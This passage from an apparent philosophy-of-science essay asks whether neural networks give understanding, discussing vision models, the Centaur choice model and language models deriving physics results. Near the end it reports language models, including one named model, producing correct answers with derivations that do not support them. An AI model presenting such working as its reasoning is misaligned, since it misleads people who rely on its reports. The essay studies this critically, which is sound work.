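In neuroscience and psychology, researchers sometimes offer a neural network as a model of what they are studying, and the way it works can then be a hypothesis about how the brain or human learning works. Beisbart notes that people can regard a neural network as a very simple model of brain tissue or of human learning. This does not help in most sciences, because they do not study brains or learners. The layers of a weather network, for example, do not stand for layers of the atmosphere.

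Many researchers have compared the layers of image networks with the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognising objects. If successive layers corresponded to successive areas, describing what a layer does would also describe part of the brain. The units of the decoders that Chirimuuta discusses, however, do not stand for cells, and only a decoder's overall function is supposed to match what the cells compute.

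Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think that the question in their title is too vague to answer until people say what they mean by an explanation, which aspect of vision they want to explain, and which features of the network they attribute to the brain. Nobody thinks that a layer has as many units as a brain area has cells, so a difference in those numbers does not matter. But a researcher who claims that the layers match the brain areas in order can be wrong. Sexton and Love tested this claim by replacing activity in a network with recorded brain activity. Even activity from early visual areas let the network classify objects properly only when they matched it to a late layer.

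Colaço and colleagues add that people need to say what has to be intelligible, and to whom. A scientist might understand a network but not how its activity corresponds to that of the brain. Someone who has worked with networks for years may also find them much less mysterious than an outsider does. The point about experience is fair, though even an expert cannot keep millions of weights in mind.

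Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reviewed the evidence on how people and networks recognise objects at a glance. They judged networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of human behaviour on this task.

One recommended measure is whether people and networks make mistakes on the same images. Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 out of 100 images correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will share only about one, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. If the same images are difficult for both, they could share as many as ten. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference. Networks of that period tended to rely on texture where people rely on shape.

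Wichmann and Geirhos valued simple models but doubted that a simple model could ever predict something as complicated as object recognition. If they are right, people may have to choose between a model of vision they can grasp and one that predicts well.

### Centaur

Two years later, *Nature* published a much broader model, this time of human choices, called Centaur. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on written accounts of 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices in these experiments.

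The researchers then tested Centaur on participants who were not in the training data. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. The geometric average of the probabilities Centaur gave to the options people chose was about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

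Critics disputed that this explained anything about the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues called Centaur "a model without a theory" and reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the tasks and found that Centaur could still outperform the specialised models. A person without the instructions would not know what to do, so Centaur's predictions may rely partly on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices.

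These results count heavily against treating Centaur as a description of how people think. But Binz and colleagues also used it in a way that doesn't require it to be one. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by several experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this rule into a formula, which predicted people's choices less well than Centaur did.

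They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not. In these choices, people had often sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They therefore replaced the strict rule with one that weighs the majority's view and the experts' reliability together, and the new formula predicted about as well as Centaur.

The result is a short account of how people chose, and anyone can use it to work out what would happen if the best expert changed her mind. It may still be wrong about how people think, since different processes can produce the same choices. But in this experiment, at least, the researchers predicted choices better without understanding them any less. They could use Centaur to see how much their first formula had left out without having to understand Centaur itself.

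### Person and machine as one knower

If no short account exists, one suggestion is to let the scientist reason with the network's help, by running it to find out what would have happened in other conditions. Philosophers had a similar argument about mathematics after a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko objected that no human could survey the proof, and Paul Teller replied that a human could survey it with a computer. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued more generally that a person and a tool can form a single thinking system.

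Beisbart objects that people who ask whether networks provide understanding usually want to know what humans can understand without further help. If the scientist needs the network to draw every conclusion, then only the combined system of person and machine understands the storm, which does not answer their question. He also objects that the network may not contain an explanation at all, in which case the combined system does not have one either.

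The second objection does not apply to a network that is known to contain the right explanation, and Beisbart accepts that the combined system could then draw on that explanation. The first objection seems too strict if it rules out all help. A meteorologist who needs a calculator to work out how fast moist air rises can still understand why it rises, because she knows which calculation she needs and what the answer means.

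However often the scientist runs the network, she cannot state the explanation in her own words or recognise it if a colleague offers it. An ordinary weather network cannot do these things for her, because it outputs only forecasts. So even if the two count as a single knower, that knower lacks some of the abilities that understanding requires.

### A new kind of explanation

Another way to relax the demand is to accept networks as a new kind of explanation. Many philosophers already think there are several kinds with no single feature in common, so adding one more may seem harmless. Beisbart denies that merely reproducing an event explains it, and he also objects to introducing new kinds of explanation without need. Even if explanations have only a family resemblance, he thinks a new kind should still have one of the usual ingredients, such as a law or a cause.

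He also considers the view that networks are scientific models and explain as other models do. Some models explain because they contain laws, causes or mechanisms, and others perhaps because they are easy to picture and connect with a story. Scientists typically do not know that a network has any of these features. It could still describe a pattern in the data without explaining it, just as a bell curve can describe people's heights without explaining why people are as tall as they are.

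A supporter of the new kind of explanation could answer that the network does contain causes, but too many for a person to follow. That answers Beisbart's main complaint. It would then be reasonable to call the network's contents an explanation, and some philosophers hold that a model can explain something even if people barely understand it.

An explanation that nobody can follow would not give anyone explanatory understanding, because nobody could use it. It is like a correct proof in a language that nobody can read. People might value it highly for its predictions and still want a version they could understand.

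### Explanations in words

Language models can supply something close to a translation, because they can state an explanation or a derivation in sentences and equations that people can check. They have also become very good at difficult science. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. In October 2026, the researchers reported that the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had found the correct answer to 49 of them, for an average of under three dollars each. They had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but experts rechecked them and found mistakes in their own solutions.

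In one problem, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the agent has to calculate the typical width of the disturbances that develop above it. This requires solving the Navier–Stokes equations on a computer. As with a conventional simulation, a physicist cannot follow all the arithmetic, but she can check which equations the agent used and how it set up the flow. If the derivation is sound, it can help her understand why the disturbances have that width.

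However, Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so the 49 correct answers do not show how good the derivations were. Experts can easily spot some mistakes in the steps. For example, in a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two of the weaker agents used published formulas that hold only in five dimensions.

The one problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that produces a given curve. This is closer to what scientists do when they look for an unknown law, but one problem is weak evidence, especially since its solution involved some play on the wording.

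*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded five models on the separate steps of their derivations in theoretical physics. The models got between 49% and 68% of the problems entirely right when deriving published results. In other problems, they had to work out what would follow if the theory were different. Access to tools helped four of the models complete more of these, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. Because the problems and models differ from those in *TheoPhysEval*, the lower scores do not measure how much final answers overstate a model's ability.

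Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, asked how often a correct answer comes with a derivation that doesn't support it. They gave 75 problems to 39 models and had another language model judge the derivations. On average, 7.2% of the correct answers had this fault. The rate was 20% to 40% for models in the Llama family and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

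One of the faulty derivations came from Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to find the central charge c, a number that characterises certain quantum field theories, for a theory that depends on a parameter λ. The model gave the correct answer,

c = 1 − 3(2λ − 1)².

The last line of the model's working before the answer implies that c = 2 for every λ, but when λ is 2, the correct value is 1 − 27 = −26. The model mentioned "careful sign tracking" and then gave the right formula. A student who trusted this derivation would have the right answer but no explanation of it.

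Liu and colleagues call such derivations unfaithful and suggest that the answers may come from memory. But their test is whether the derivation justifies the answer, not whether it reports how the model found it. A model that had memorised the correct formula could write a flawless derivation afterwards. This is realistic, since the agents in *TheoPhysEval* did almost as well without internet access, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the agents have memorised much of the physics literature. A model's report that it had guessed might be accurate, but it would explain nothing about physics.

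A physicist who wants to understand the theory needs a correct derivation that she can follow. It doesn't matter whether the model used that derivation to find the answer, just as readers of a published proof seldom know how the mathematician thought of it. But how the model found the answer does matter if she wants to rely on its next answer without checking the derivation, or to claim that the network itself contains the explanation. To find out, she would have to examine the network or test it in other ways, because a convincing derivation is not evidence of how the model reached the answer.

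Stating an explanation in words also does not shorten it. If the shortest correct derivation filled ten thousand pages, a physicist might accept the result after a computer had checked every line but still be unable to say why it was true.

In physics, people can often check a derivation against laws they already accept. If someone asks a language model why a patient developed schizophrenia, the reply may be clear and plausible, but there is no accepted theory to check it against. It would be a how-possibly explanation, and researchers would have to test it on patients. It would at least state a cause they could test, which Deep Patient does not do.

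A language model could also add the textbook account of thunderstorms to a weather network's forecast. That account might be right about the storm even if it misdescribed what the weather network computed. The forecaster would understand why the storm came if readings from the valley showed warm, moist air beneath much colder air, and she could use the account to work out what would have happened on a drier morning.
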